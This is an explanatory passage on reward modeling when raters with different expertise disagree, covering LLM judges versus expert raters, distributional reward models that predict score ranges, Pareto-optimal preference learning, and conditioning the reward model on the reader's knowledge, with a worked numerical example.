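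But an expert who is only rating an answer for helpfulness may check whether it covers everything a reader might want, while the same expert may want just two sentences when fixing a program. In the typing study by Park and colleagues, people rated answers to their own questions and preferred those written for their level.

The raters' degree of expertise also matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines how researchers test long, researched answers, compared "deep experts" with "near-experts", whose knowledge matched the topic less closely. A language-model judge generally agreed more with the near-experts, except on whether an answer was relevant, where it agreed with deep experts 54.7% of the time and near-experts 43.3%. Developers who replace human raters with a model may therefore get ratings like those of a well-informed outsider, which are a poor guide to what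 a specialist would find superfluous.

### Giving different listeners different scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the example, both the long and the short answer would get a wide range, from which the developer could tell that raters disagree about them for some unrecorded reason.

They tested this on conversations that Anthropic had collected, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When they trained on one set at a time, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one set and 77% for the other. When they mixed the two sets without labels, it accounted for only 53%, which showed that information was missing. The researchers then ranked replies by the low end of their range of scores, so that a reply had to be acceptable on both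 helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version, the reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 13% of manipulative prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

For explanations, the same cautious ranking might favour the short answer with its terms explained, because neither novices nor experts would dislike it. But the experiment didn't include either group, and the assistant can't tell from a range of scores which kind of user it is talking to.

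*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out another limitation. A range of scores for each answer doesn't show which choices came from the same people. The rater who wanted the short answer about floats probably also wanted the short one about rounding. The paper's method tries to keep a complete and consistent set of preferences for each group. This could give a developer one reward for novices and another for experts, though the assistant would then have to choose between them.

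The more direct solution is to give the reward model information about who is asking. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes a growing literature on personalized and group-aware reward models, prompted by evidence that people want different things. In its experiments, adding four measurements to the text, including length but not what the rater knew, improved how well ten models could tell preferred replies from rejected ones. Each measurement had only a weak effect alone and mattered more in combination.

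An ordinary reward model already reads the prompt, so a developer could add a line there about the reader's knowledge. Suppose 70% of raters are novices and the rest are experts, and that 90% of the novices prefer the long answer while 90% of the experts prefer the short one. Overall, 66% of raters choose the long answer, and a model trained without the extra line gives it a reward 0.66 higher than the short answer's. With the line, the long answer's reward is 2.2 higher for novices and 2.2 lower for experts, and neither group needs a length penalty.

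The developer would need to record how much each rater knows about each question. A job title wouldn't be enough, since a computer scientist can be a novice in quantum mechanics. The raters would also have to judge answers to questions they might really ask. Otherwise the reward for answers to experts could be based on ratings from people who were imagining a beginner as the reader, and specialists would again get explanations of basics such as binary storage.
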